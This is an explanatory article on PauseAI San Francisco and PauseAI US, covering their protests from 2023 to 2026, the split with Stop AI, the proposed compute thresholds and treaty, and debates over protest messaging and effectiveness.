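# PauseAI San Francisco: its demands, its message and its case for public protest

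## The group and its protests in San Francisco

PauseAI San Francisco is a group of Bay Area volunteers who want governments to halt the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the training runs meant to surpass them). It is the local arm of PauseAI US, a non-profit that Holly Elmore founded and directs. PauseAI US developed alongside PauseAI, an international movement that began in the Netherlands. From 2023 onwards, people from these groups protested outside the San Francisco offices of companies that train frontier models.

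The protesters are worried because the largest AI companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly every task, including long-term planning, while experts still cannot explain how existing systems work internally. Gordon (2024), in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, reports that many experts conclude people could badly misjudge how a much more powerful system will act, and could lose control of it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three "godfathers" of deep learning (the technique behind modern AI), have said publicly that the technology could lead to human extinction. The third, Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, disagrees and has accused people of exploiting the fear.

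Estimates of the danger vary widely. PauseAI US, citing surveys of researchers, gives a one-in-six chance of extinction from uncontrollable AI, while PauseAI (2024), announcing a protest that May, gave average estimates of 9% to 40%. Elmore does not emphasize extinction much when she talks to passers-by. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an early 2024 interview, she argued that making something very powerful without knowing how to control it is bad enough, and that most people she meets on the street understand this quickly.

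In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Its signatories included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. That May, Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) traces the group's name to the letter.

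Elmore came to the cause separately. She has a Harvard doctorate in evolutionary biology, had worked on wild animal welfare at a think tank, and had spent years in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. She told The Inside View that she did no work on AI until April 2023, when polls taken after the letter showed wide public support for regulation. She expected others in AI safety to start campaigning in public, but they were less keen than she had thought, so she began campaigning herself and set about incorporating PauseAI US.

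Both groups ask for an indefinite pause, lasting until it is safe to continue, rather than the letter's six months. Elmore describes PauseAI US and the Future of Life Institute as completely independent, though the institute funds both PauseAI US and the international body. It is the international body's largest single funder, according to Goldman.

### Who belongs to what

PauseAI Global, the international body, runs the movement's main website and social media accounts. According to PauseAI, national groups set strategy for their countries, look after local communities, and typically have their own website and legal entity. PauseAI US is the American national group, and PauseAI SF is a local community under it. The two can be hard to tell apart, since PauseAI US gives San Francisco as its location and Elmore was still living across the bay in Berkeley in April 2026. Local leaders are part-time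 volunteers. In *Local Group Leader*, a recruiting notice for San Francisco, PauseAI US asks for 5 to 15 hours a week of planning direct actions, gathering signatures and meeting elected officials, in coordination with the national office.

The San Francisco group does not appear to have its own platform. PauseAI SF advertises an informal happy hour every three weeks at a bar on Mission Street, with only a one-line aim (organising for an international treaty) and a link to the PauseAI US website. In practice, its demands are those of PauseAI US, which says no one should build more powerful systems until people know how to keep them safe.

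Elmore speaks for PauseAI US, while Maxime Fournes, the chief executive, and Meindertsma, who now chairs the board, speak for the international body. The international body has withdrawn its endorsement of the American one, according to a post titled *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety community argues. PauseAI's *About Us* lists all three people and describes Elmore as head of the American chapter, a description that is out of date or was never quite accurate. Neither organisation's statements commit the other, even where both ask for the same thing. One writer on LessWrong proposed that Elmore give up the "PauseAI US" name to the international body, start an organisation with a more polemical name, and be slightly more careful about criticising people.

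### The protests, 2023 to 2024

Five protests in San Francisco carry the PauseAI name or Elmore's.

- 20 May 2023, OpenAI's headquarters. PauseAI's *San Francisco's 3-Day Picket* (2023) called people out for three days to press for an international summit on AI safety. Turnout unknown.
- 29 September 2023, Meta's office at 250 Howard Street. The complaint was that Meta publishes the weights of its models, the numbers that make up a trained model. Turnout 25, by Elmore's count.
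- 21 October 2023, a city park. This was one of seven protests around the world ahead of the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. San Francisco turnout unknown.
- 12 February 2024, OpenAI. The occasion was OpenAI's new willingness to work with the military. "Dozens" came, according to VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office, opposing military AI and AGI*.
- 13 May 2024, OpenAI. Protests took place in thirteen countries that day, a week before a second AI summit in Seoul. KQED's *As OpenAI unveils big update, protesters call for pause* put the San Francisco crowd at about a dozen.

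The record of the May 2023 picket is the least clear of these. PauseAI billed it beforehand as the first protest in history about AI safety, but its account of its origins now names a protest three days later, at Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, as the first. Elmore, whose first protest of any kind was the one at Meta, has described the Meta protest as perhaps the first in the United States. The May 2023 picket may have been very small.

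The Meta protest was more Elmore's than PauseAI's. PauseAI marks it "not officially PauseAI" on its list of past events, and the press notice that appeared as insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023) names Elmore as organiser and describes the protesters only as "concerned citizens". They objected to Meta releasing its models' weights, because anyone who has the weights can run a model on their own machines and alter it, including by removing its safety measures, and Meta cannot recall what it has released. *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation*, the call to attend, asked Meta to stop before it released more capable models.

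Elmore told The Inside View that she could barely handle the press interest in the Meta protest. She suspected that many reporters already had things they wanted to write about Meta and used the protest as a reason to write them. Three weeks later, she was ready for the same level of interest in the October protest. *Tomorrow, the largest AI safety protest ever*, posted the day before, announced simultaneous protests in six countries, and the San Francisco contingent turned out in orange shirts. The press paid less attention than she had hoped. She was unsure why, but her best guess was that people understand a complaint more easily when protesters stand in front of a company's building and ask that company to stop than when they gather in a park to talk about a summit in another country, with no obvious antagonist.

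That guess shaped the next protest, which Elmore planned for OpenAI at the end of the working day so that protesters could talk to employees as they left. She had already planned a general protest against the leading AI developer, and it would have gone ahead without the military story that became its headline issue. OpenAI then deleted a ban on military uses from its usage policy, and days later came reports that it had taken on the Pentagon as a client. (Elmore called the document OpenAI's charter in the interview; VentureBeat identifies it as the usage policy.) The interviewer thought it risky to accuse a company over a contract whose contents outsiders didn't know. Elmore answered that OpenAI kept such things from the public on purpose, and that the real reason for picketing it was its lead in AI. A supporter on the call added that OpenAI had described the work as cybersecurity tools,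 and that the worry was how easily the company had changed its rules.

By May 2024 the crowd had shrunk to about a dozen. The protest took place on the same morning that OpenAI unveiled a faster model with new audio and video abilities. Liron Shapira spoke for PauseAI there, and some of the signs urged OpenAI's staff to quit. Gordon counted about 20 people in London that day, so San Francisco's turnout was not unusually low. Elmore is relaxed about small numbers. She told The Inside View that many people in technology find a small crowd humiliating and would never start that way, but that everything she has organised started small and grew. The San Francisco figures for 2023 and 2024 do not show growth, but two of the five counts are missing, so the figures are too incomplete to establish a trend.

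PauseAI later announced international protests for November 2024 and February 2025, but did not name San Francisco in either listing. In June 2025, it held what it calls its biggest protest to that point, outside Google DeepMind's office in London.

### The split with Stop AI

PauseAI organised the February 2024 protest with No AGI, a group named after artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do any intellectual task that a human can. Sam Kirchner, who led No AGI, thought nobody should ever build such a machine, but Elmore was open to building one once people could do so safely.

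Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, a veteran of civil disobedience over abortion rights, had both been involved in PauseAI but wanted to take actions that broke the law. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. The pair launched Stop AI in 2024.

Anyone who joins a PauseAI protest accepts a written code of conduct. It requires protesters to avoid physical and verbal aggression, obey local, regional and national law, and follow police instructions so long as these do not conflict with their own rights or safety. A nonviolent protester can still break the law, for example by sitting down in a doorway and waiting for the police, and the quarrel with Stop AI's founders was over the requirement to obey the law.

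FOX 11's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* describes a protest at which Stop AI members planned to sit in front of OpenAI's doors and police arrested three people for trespassing. KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* reported that Reichstadter was jailed again in December 2025 after returning to OpenAI, apparently in breach of a court order. Stop AI also differs from PauseAI in its aims. Kirchner told Campbell (2025), in *SF protesters warn of 'human extinction' with AI's increasing intelligence*, that the group's main demand was a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence and anything beyond it.

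In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned police that Kirchner was threatening to kill people at its offices. He had already disappeared after allegedly assaulting another Stop AI leader in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Stop AI has since said that it removed both founders in 2025 and has always been nonviolent. Goldman was writing just after the April 2026 attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, when reporters were asking about both groups at once. The similar names and shared history don't help PauseAI, but the sit-ins and arrests at OpenAI's doors were Stop AI's.

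### The marches of 2026

The largest crowds came to events that PauseAI did not organise. Stop the AI Race is a third group, organised by Michaël Trazzi, the podcaster who had interviewed Elmore for The Inside View two years earlier. It has its own demand, that the heads of AI companies promise to pause if every rival pauses too.

Its first march, on 21 March 2026, went from Anthropic to OpenAI to xAI and finished in Dolores Park. Stop the AI Race advertised it as peaceful and nonviolent. The xAI stop was at 3180 18th Street, where PauseAI had called its picket of OpenAI in 2023. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, counted "dozens" outside Anthropic. Futurism quotes Trazzi calling the march the biggest AI safety protest in American history. Both may be right, since earlier protests were small, but VentureBeat also reported "dozens" in February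 2024, so the press counts alone cannot confirm Trazzi's claim. Reichstadter was in the crowd, and a Stop AI leader told Goldman that her group had taken part.

The second march, on 11 July 2026, was bigger and went from OpenAI's headquarters in Mission Bay to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hunter (2026), in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*, put the crowd at "hundreds", and the writer Robin Sloan, who marched, put it in the "low hundreds". Another group organised the march, but PauseAI's slogan and colours were present. Hunter photographed protesters holding a giant orange "PAUSE AI" banner beneath OpenAI's building.

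Later in the year, Trazzi announced another march at short notice in *Michael Trazzi's quick takes*. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had by then called for government help in pacing frontier development. The march would pass OpenAI and Anthropic and end at City Hall, where the marchers would ask the mayor and the board of supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause within San Francisco.

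## What the group demands and how it words it

The international body sets out the terms of the global pause in the PauseAI Proposal, which it has revised several times. PauseAI US (2024) also adopted the proposal in a fundraising post that November, saying that its protests carry the proposal's message and that it would lobby for the proposal whoever was in office.

### What would stop, and what would end the pause

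In the version of 9 October 2024, PauseAI (2024) asked governments to forbid the training of any general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 unless someone could guarantee its safety. A system counted as more powerful if it met any one of these conditions:

- it has more than 10^12 parameters (a trillion of the adjustable numbers that make up a model);
- its training takes more than 10^25 operations (single steps of arithmetic);
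- people expect its capabilities to exceed GPT-4's.

PauseAI exempts narrow AI, giving the example of image recognition for diagnosing cancer. Smaller general models could also go ahead, but an international agency would have to approve new training runs above a much lower size, perhaps a billion parameters.

A common rule of thumb shows how the limits work. The operations needed to train a model come to about six times its parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

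6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24

That is 63% of the compute limit, and the model has 7% of the permitted parameters. Its developer could train it on about 24 trillion tokens before reaching the compute limit. The model may still fall under the capability condition, because developers keep getting better results from the same amount of compute, and a model of this size trained with newer methods could outperform GPT-4. It would need the agency's approval in any case, because its 70 billion parameters exceed the one-billion threshold.

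The capability condition is also the hardest to apply. A regulator can work out parameters and operations from the plan for a training run, but has to forecast what the finished model will be able to do. In February 2025, PauseAI replaced the comparison to GPT-4 with an expected score above 86%, roughly GPT-4's own score, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects (PauseAI, 2025). The new test is easier to check but narrower, since a model could do badly on exam questions and still be very good at breaking into computers. The limits on parameters and operations stayed the same. PauseAI now called the pause "temporary" and aimed it at "the most powerful general AI systems", without mentioning GPT-4.

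Companies have since released models far better than GPT-4. Taken literally, the 2024 and 2025 thresholds would ban training new models as good as the ones people already use, which is more of a rollback than a pause. PauseAI did not ask companies to delete existing models, but it wanted to allow deployment only of models without dangerous capabilities. A regulator could apply that test to products already on sale.

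More recent wording avoids the difficulty. In 2026, Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes of the international body described the goal as a global moratorium on training "the most capable systems" (*Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*). This seems to mean that the limit would be set at the frontier as it stands when governments sign. In its standing statement, PauseAI US asks for a pause above "a threshold of computing power" but gives no figure. It adds that people could keep enjoying the safe systems below the threshold.

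The pause would end only once people know how to build more powerful systems safely and keep them under democratic control. PauseAI offers no test for either condition. It accepts that the alignment problem (how to make an AI system reliably pursue what people want) may have no solution, in which case it would never allow the training of such systems. How much its demand differs from Stop AI's permanent ban therefore depends partly on the results of alignment research.

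### A treaty with inspectors

PauseAI does not expect countries or companies to give up a competitive advantage for long while others carry on, so it wants a treaty. In 2024 it wanted every UN member state to sign. By February 2025 governments had held three AI summits without agreeing anything binding, and PauseAI asked for a new treaty-making process that would be fast, involve both the United States and China, and give no single country a veto. The last two requirements are in tension, because if a treaty needs both countries, either can block it by staying out.

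The agency would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Besides approving training runs, it would approve deployments after outside testers had looked for dangerous capabilities. In the April version of the proposal, PauseAI (2026) named it the AI Safety Agency and added that a large enough coalition of countries could veto the deployment of a superhuman system even if it was safe, for instance because they objected to its instructions or to the values its makers had given it. This veto is the proposal's most concrete form of "democratic control", and it gives that control to governments.

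Inspectors would mostly watch hardware. Frontier training needs specialised chips from a highly concentrated supply chain, and PauseAI's list of checks includes tracking chips, inspecting data centres and chip factories, monitoring energy use and encouraging whistleblowers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which Meindertsma co-wrote, calls such a system a "Compute Pause Button" because it would prevent dangerous training by restricting access to computing.

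The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, has drafted a more detailed treaty. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a technical body would update the compute thresholds as needed. In an emergency, its director-general could change important thresholds for up to thirty days without the approval of an executive council. PauseAI's proposal has no such mechanism, and its fixed numbers went out of date within two years. But MIRI's council would begin with the United States and China and decide unanimously, so each country would have a veto, which PauseAI wants to rule out.

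### Liability and the burden of proof

Besides the treaty, PauseAI US asks for federal and state safeguards on frontier AI development. Its standing statement calls for government regulation of the chips needed to train and run the most powerful systems. In 2024 it ran workshops to help people write to and call California legislators about SB 1047, a state bill on the safety of the largest models. The governor vetoed the bill that September.

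It then worked with Gabriel Weil, a law professor, on a version of SB 1047 that it aimed to put to California's voters on the 2026 ballot. This version would have added strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm from its system even if it took reasonable care. In November 2024 the project still needed funders, and PauseAI US expected it to have "progressed as far as it can" by the middle of 2025. The international proposal would similarly make a model's creators liable for crimes people commit with it. PauseAI expects this to give developers more reason to make their models safe.

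Liability applies only after the harm, though, and nobody could collect damages for extinction. Elmore's larger aim is to make developers prove beforehand that AI is safe. In October 2023 the LessWrong user jacobjacob brought her together with Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety and had joined her protest at Meta, for *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*. She told Miles that she wanted to end a "bizarre situation" in which critics have to prove that AI is dangerous.

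Miles thought it was wrong to require this proof in advance for most AI. Companies normally release a technology, people find the faults and complain, and the companies or governments fix them. If developers had to prove beforehand that nothing was wrong, he argued, many problems that AI could solve would go unsolved for longer. But he made an exception for artificial general intelligence, because such a system might pursue its own goals instead of people's. He and Elmore disagreed about which systems should need such proof. PauseAI's written proposal exempts narrow AI, which puts it closer to Miles's view than to what Elmore said that day. When the worry came up that "Pause AI" might sound like a halt to all development and deployment, including useful narrow systems, she answered that she did mean development and deployment.

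The word "safe" posed another problem, since no technology has zero risk. Elmore replied that how much risk to accept for how much benefit is subjective, and that most people are cautious about risks this large. She assumed that any pause would eventually end, and pictured a delay of "some decades".

### Overhang and non-compliance

A pause on training would not by itself stop factories from making chips or researchers from improving algorithms. Unused progress would build up, a problem known as hardware overhang, and a developer could put all of it into one training run when the pause ended. Suppose, for illustration, that the chips available for training double every year and that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result every year. After a five-year pause, the first new run could use 2^5 × 2^5, or about 1,000, times the effective computing of the last one. Without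 a pause, effective computing would grow fourfold each year, and developers would have time to test one model before building the next.

*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that such a jump could concentrate immense power in one or a few AI systems. It also objects that alignment researchers would have to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4. That objection is weaker if the pause freezes development at today's frontier, since researchers could then study much stronger models.

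As a long-term policy, PauseAI wants governments to consider limiting advances in chips and the publication of more efficient training methods, which would shrink both causes of the overhang. If the stock of chips stayed level in the example above, the jump would fall from about 1,000 to 32, and if algorithms also stopped improving, there would be no jump. To stop algorithms improving, though, governments would have to police ideas, a far more intrusive power than inspecting data centres. PauseAI compares this to the existing bans on illegal pornography and, in the 2026 version, to limits on dangerous biological research. An agency could also spread out the jump by raising the threshold in steps instead of removing it all at once, provided that countries kept obeying the agency after the pause.

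AI would still make some progress during the pause despite the limits. In the discussion around *Is Pausing AI Possible*, one sceptic guessed that a strictly enforced compute threshold would only slow AI development by a factor of two to four, because companies could spread training across many sites and use their computing more efficiently. The same person doubted that even the best policies could delay superhuman AI by more than a couple of years. On the same forum, Tan pointed out that developers increasingly get better results by giving a finished model more computing while it works on a problem, which a limit on training would not restrict. The PauseAI US request at least partly addresses this, because it covers chips that run AI as well as chips that train it.

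Rivals who refuse to stop are a harder problem. When more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government in July 2026 to help pace the industry, *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) found no sign that Beijing wanted to slow down. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* (Australian Institute of International Affairs) argues more generally that states increasingly connect AI with survival and military advantage and will not restrain it, even conditionally. A pause that only careful countries observe might then do harm. *We're Not Ready* takes the risks seriously but raises the worry that less concerned developers would race ahead and protective measures would fall further behind.

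Felix De Simone, who lobbies Congress for PauseAI US, argues that superintelligence is a "doomsday device" rather than a weapon, so a country gains nothing by building it first. He cites nuclear non-proliferation agreements as a precedent and suggests chip tracking to detect violations. His argument should persuade a government that expects to lose control of such a system, but one that expects to keep control would still have a reason to race, even with inspections in place.

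PauseAI's position on whether one country should pause before others do is slightly inconsistent. It says that individual countries, above all the United States, should pause now, but da Rui and Fournes agree that a unilateral pause is "no long-term answer". Elmore has said she personally thinks even a pause by the United States alone would make the world safer, because competitors would no longer have American frontier research to imitate.

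### The conditional pause

Stop the AI Race demands that the chief executive of every major AI company publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other major company in the world "credibly does the same" (Sloan, 2026, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*), so no company would have to pause while its major rivals continued. Sloan would not have joined a march against AI in general, but liked that companies "could conceivably" meet this demand.

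PauseAI asks governments to impose a halt. A conditional pause is much easier for a company to accept, because the company gives up nothing until everyone else pauses. Sloan quotes a statement from the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, that comes close to such a promise. In the statement, the company expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

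The promise is weak because every company could make it and none would have to stop. If each waits for the others, they can all continue without breaking it, so someone still has to set a date and check that everybody keeps to it. That would require most of the inspections in PauseAI's treaty. The promise also lacks a threshold and a condition for starting again. It may be mainly useful politically, since a chief executive who has made it can no longer tell legislators that the company would refuse to stop under any circumstances.

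### Why "Pause AI"

Elmore chose the slogan "Pause AI" partly because she thinks almost any version of a pause that people imagine on hearing it would be good. She told Miles that messages about alignment can seem to ask for the opposite of what they mean. "Align AI" could easily sound like a request to build more and better AI. PauseAI US adds that alignment gives people outside the technical field nothing obvious to do. Elmore did not discuss "Regulate AI" in the dialogue, but it has a similar weakness, since a company can support some regulation and carry on training.

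Her experience at Meta strengthened this preference. She thought "Meta, don't share your model weights" was a simple message, but some people found it too technical. Someone on Twitter took it as a claim that foreign companies could not build models as good as Meta's, and implied that she was racist.

Miles's own sign at that protest read "Careful Now". He wasn't sure what else he could fit on a sign and fully endorse. Shouting for a policy felt "almost dishonest" to him when he thought there was at least a 20% chance it would make things worse. He compared careful thinking to work in a semiconductor clean room, and political argument to mud wrestling. He feared that people who phrase things to persuade forget why they did so and come to believe the distorted version.

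Elmore answered that a slogan leaves out detail but is still accurate. She argued that people who see "Pause AI" learn that AI is dangerous and that there is something they can support, and that they don't take it as a legal text. When jacobjacob suggested adding "but not sure" to the slogan, she called this "a terrible idea". She was more open to "Pause God-like AI", which narrows the claim, though she worried some people would get stuck on whether an AI can be like a god.

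Her defence works well for the length of the pause or the means of enforcing it, since "Pause AI" specifies neither. It works less well for narrow AI, because a passer-by could reasonably think that the protesters want to stop the cancer-diagnosis software that the proposal exempts. "Pause Frontier AI", another option from the dialogue, would correct that. By the end, Miles had come to think that pausing was better than not pausing, but he was still unsure whether advocating a pause made things better.

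### Whether to lead with extinction

Miles also warned against giving too many reasons. If an advocate makes three arguments, he said, opponents can answer the weakest and appear to win. Elmore was not convinced that this holds outside formal debate, and PauseAI US has not followed his advice. Its 2024 post describes a coalition that includes artists worried about copyright, actors worried about digital copies of themselves, and climate activists. Most of the leaders are motivated by the risk of extinction, but everyone in the coalition makes the same demand.

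Critics of the extinction message have often said that it distracts from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms to society or emphasised its benefits, and then reported how worried they were about different risks. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe and did not lower concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout.

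The experiments are good evidence against the distraction charge, at least for a brief exposure to headlines. They don't show which message a protest organiser should use, because they measured worry, not willingness to march or write to a legislator. In announcing the results, Hoes said that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* objected strongly to that phrase but accepted the finding.

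*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) supports efforts to engage the public, but finds that talk of extinction has not produced sustained mobilisation. It recommends talking about nearer harms, such as those to jobs, relationships and mental health. Other campaigners already do this. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported signs reading "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers" at a rally outside OpenAI in October 2026, organised by a group called Irreplaceable. About two dozen people came, so focusing on nearer harms did not guarantee a large turnout either.

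PauseAI's *Core Messaging and Talking Points* tells speakers "Don't lead with science fiction" and to begin with things people have already seen, such as AI writing emails or replacing customer service workers, before explaining that much more powerful systems are on the way. Its *Communication Strategy* recommends citing eminent scientists, because many people first dismiss the extreme scenario as crazy. De Simone has been more direct in Congress. By November 2024 he had spoken to 16 offices, many of which had never heard of the risk of losing control of AI, and he found them more receptive to it than one might expect. He reported this in a thread about funding his own work, and receptive staff are still far from a vote. He also advised calling a pause "pro-safe innovation".

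## Why Elmore thinks public pressure is neglected

Elmore set out her case for campaigning in public in an essay of September 2023, five months after she started working on AI. It rests on four claims:

- Public advocacy has changed policy before.
- Most Americans already lean towards slowing AI down.
- People in AI safety have put most of their effort into the inside game (seeking change from within companies and governments) and little into the outside game (putting public pressure on them).
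- Outside pressure makes the insiders more effective.

She concluded that public advocacy was the biggest opportunity open to people worried about AI. She added that, with stakes this high, it would be worth trying even if it worked only some of the time.

### Whether advocacy changes policy

Elmore's examples are American campaigns that won. The National Woman's Party pressed Woodrow Wilson and the legislatures to give women the vote, the temperance movement brought about Prohibition, and Mothers Against Drunk Drivers campaigned successfully for a drinking age of 21. But a list of winners can't show how often campaigns fail, and a movement may grow because opinion is already shifting in its favor. Prohibition is also an awkward example because the country repealed it after thirteen years. Elmore grants that cause and effect are hard to prove here.

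*Do protests work* by Dickens, who discloses a donation to PauseAI US, reviews five studies that try to get round this problem, mostly by using the weather. Rain keeps protesters at home, so researchers can compare counties where it rained unexpectedly on the day of a national protest with counties that stayed dry. If the dry counties later vote differently, and rain on other days doesn't predict such a difference, the protest probably caused it.

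Dickens pooled studies of the first Earth Day, the Tea Party protests and the 2017 Women's March, and estimated that peaceful protest moved about 1.6% of the vote towards the protesters' side. For Earth Day, survey attitudes were used in place of votes. Dickens left out a study of the Black Lives Matter protests because rain in the weeks before those protests also seemed to predict votes. Dickens then added imaginary studies with no effect, to allow for unpublished failures, and the estimate fell by half. Violent protests in the 1960s reduced the vote for the protesters' side by about 5.6 points among white voters.

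This is fairly good evidence that large, peaceful protests can win votes. It is much weaker evidence that a dozen people protesting outside OpenAI can do so, since all these protests were nationwide and drew big crowds. It also concerns voting rather than legislation. Social Change Lab, whose earlier review Dickens was checking, has low confidence that protests influence policy.

European protests against genetically modified crops are a closer precedent, because they aimed to stop a technology. *Go Mobilize* credits them with a de facto moratorium in the late 1990s, achieved without any clear disaster to help them. But Green parties in the French and German governments supported the protesters, and *Efficacy of AI Activism* points out that few elite politicians support a pause on AI. By 2026, at least one prominent politician in Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders, was sympathetic and had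 made AI danger one of his main issues.

### What people tell pollsters

In the week after the Future of Life Institute's letter, YouGov found that 58–61% of American adults supported a pause on AI research, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation where Elmore had worked, repeated the poll and found 51% support. In late August 2023, 58% still supported a six-month pause.

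In mid-2026 Elmore gave a higher figure, telling Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* that support ran at 60 to 80%, depending on which part of PauseAI US's platform a pollster asked about. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) cites an NBC News poll in which voters viewed AI more negatively, on balance, than they viewed ICE, the immigration enforcement agency.

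Polls can overstate support because agreeing with a pollster takes no effort. In one survey, almost half of American adults supported a ban on factory farming, but researchers who repeated it found support close to 15%. Support for a pause fell by only seven to ten points when Rethink Priorities repeated the pause poll. Still, the people who support a pause may not care much about it. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, which Transformer also cites, existential risk ranked last among worries about AI in every demographic group.

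Few people who worry about AI contact a politician about it. A PauseAI volunteer in Australia, replying to da Rui and Fournes, recalled being told by a politician's staff, at a first meeting, that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. The volunteer found this hard to believe, given how badly AI did in surveys, but later accepted that people can be concerned without contacting a politician. This partly supports Elmore, because if offices hear from almost nobody, a few letters could matter a lot. One letter from a volunteer in Tasmania was enough to get the offer of a meeting.

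### Inside and outside

In 2023 it was easy to show that AI safety had neglected the public. Elmore recalls asking, years earlier, why nobody talked to ordinary people about the danger, and being told that people found the subject too weird and that looking weird would harm the community. Transformer adds a strategic reason, the fear that publicity might itself start a race. That fear had some basis, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller on superintelligence partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. Elmore also worried that insiders would come to share the outlook of the companies they depend on for pay or access.

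Neglect alone doesn't make something worth doing, however. One reader of her essay asked what more public support would achieve if the public already wanted AI to go slowly, and thought it might be better to approach policymakers directly or lobby the industry to oppose new laws less. There is some evidence for the direct approach. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a three-person team at ControlAI, another campaign group, persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures publicly.

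Elmore replied that existing support would slip unless someone maintained it, because the industry would keep campaigning. Da Rui and Fournes give a more specific answer, drawn from their conference in Brussels in February 2026, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them but asked for more public support. Private persuasion may be enough to get a politician to sign a statement, which carries little political risk. Voting against a powerful industry is riskier, so pressure from constituents would matter more.

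Elmore's main example of how the two games fit together comes from animal welfare. People kept telling her they wanted "a Humane League for AI", a group that would negotiate reforms with companies, which they saw as better than protest. She pointed out that the Humane League holds protests. It also works alongside more radical groups such as Direct Action Everywhere, whose members might break into a factory farm at night, take animals away and film the conditions. This gives a meat company a reason to make a deal with the Humane League, because the alternative is worse publicity.

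Elmore expected something similar in AI. The Alignment Research Center, which evaluated companies' models, had to worry about losing access to them. She argued that if the public were angry enough, companies might beg for an evaluation.

This seems right for small concessions. A meat company can improve its barns and keep selling meat, and an AI company can let in an outside tester. A pause would stop AI companies from building what they are competing to build, so they have much more reason to fight it than to settle. Radical allies can also be a burden. A campaigner against fur farming told Elmore that sympathetic people often began by objecting to "our" tactics, such as throwing paint on fur coats, though the campaigner's organisation had never used them.

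### Politicisation, access and tone

Elmore considered politicisation the biggest risk of her plan. She imagined Donald Trump saying he wanted to "Pause AI" and his opponents rejecting the phrase overnight. She had no real remedy beyond a broad coalition, but she thought AI would become political whether or not safety advocates joined in. One reader found her discussion of this risk too brief, and asked whether Microsoft executives would have signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk if protests had started six months earlier.

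The worst case had not happened by mid-2026. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) describes a consensus in both parties that Congress should set more rules for AI, although the bills had stalled. AI had become political, in large part because of industry money.

Many people also told Elmore that AI companies would stop cooperating with the whole safety community if some of its members were hostile. She answered that animal advocates rarely worry about this, and that radical vegans can help "the reasonable ones" get a hearing. The clearest damage so far has been to relations between advocates. One commenter on da Rui and Fournes's post, whom Elmore had repeatedly attacked online, said her attacks made it hard for people in AI safety to work with PauseAI US. Another commenter read through her posts and thought she was probably a good influence overall.

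A reader urged Elmore to model her tone on Martin Luther King rather than Malcolm X, and argued that it is easier to move from considerate to confrontational than to go back. Elmore agreed that friendly tactics should come first and said she would be relieved if they kept working. She ruled out violence entirely but not future hostility, because she thinks hostility sometimes works where nothing else does.

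### From a small protest to a law

Protests are meant to affect policy in several steps. First, they show that some people are alarmed about AI. Without them, an observer could reasonably ask why nobody was protesting if AI was so dangerous, a gap Elmore calls the "missing mood". Press coverage then widens the Overton window, the range of proposals that people can voice without seeming extreme, so milder regulation starts to look moderate. Voters write to and call their legislators, who find restrictions safer to support. Elmore thinks even modest rules would help, because paperwork slows an industry down. She notes that federal agencies take an average of 3.4 years to complete an environmental assessment.

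The early steps have the best support. *Go Mobilize* finds that small AI protests received far more coverage than expected for their size, and *Efficacy of AI Activism* identifies public awareness and a wider Overton window as the most plausible results. The later steps are harder to test, but researchers have run experiments on whether radicals make moderates look better, which sociologists call the radical flank effect.

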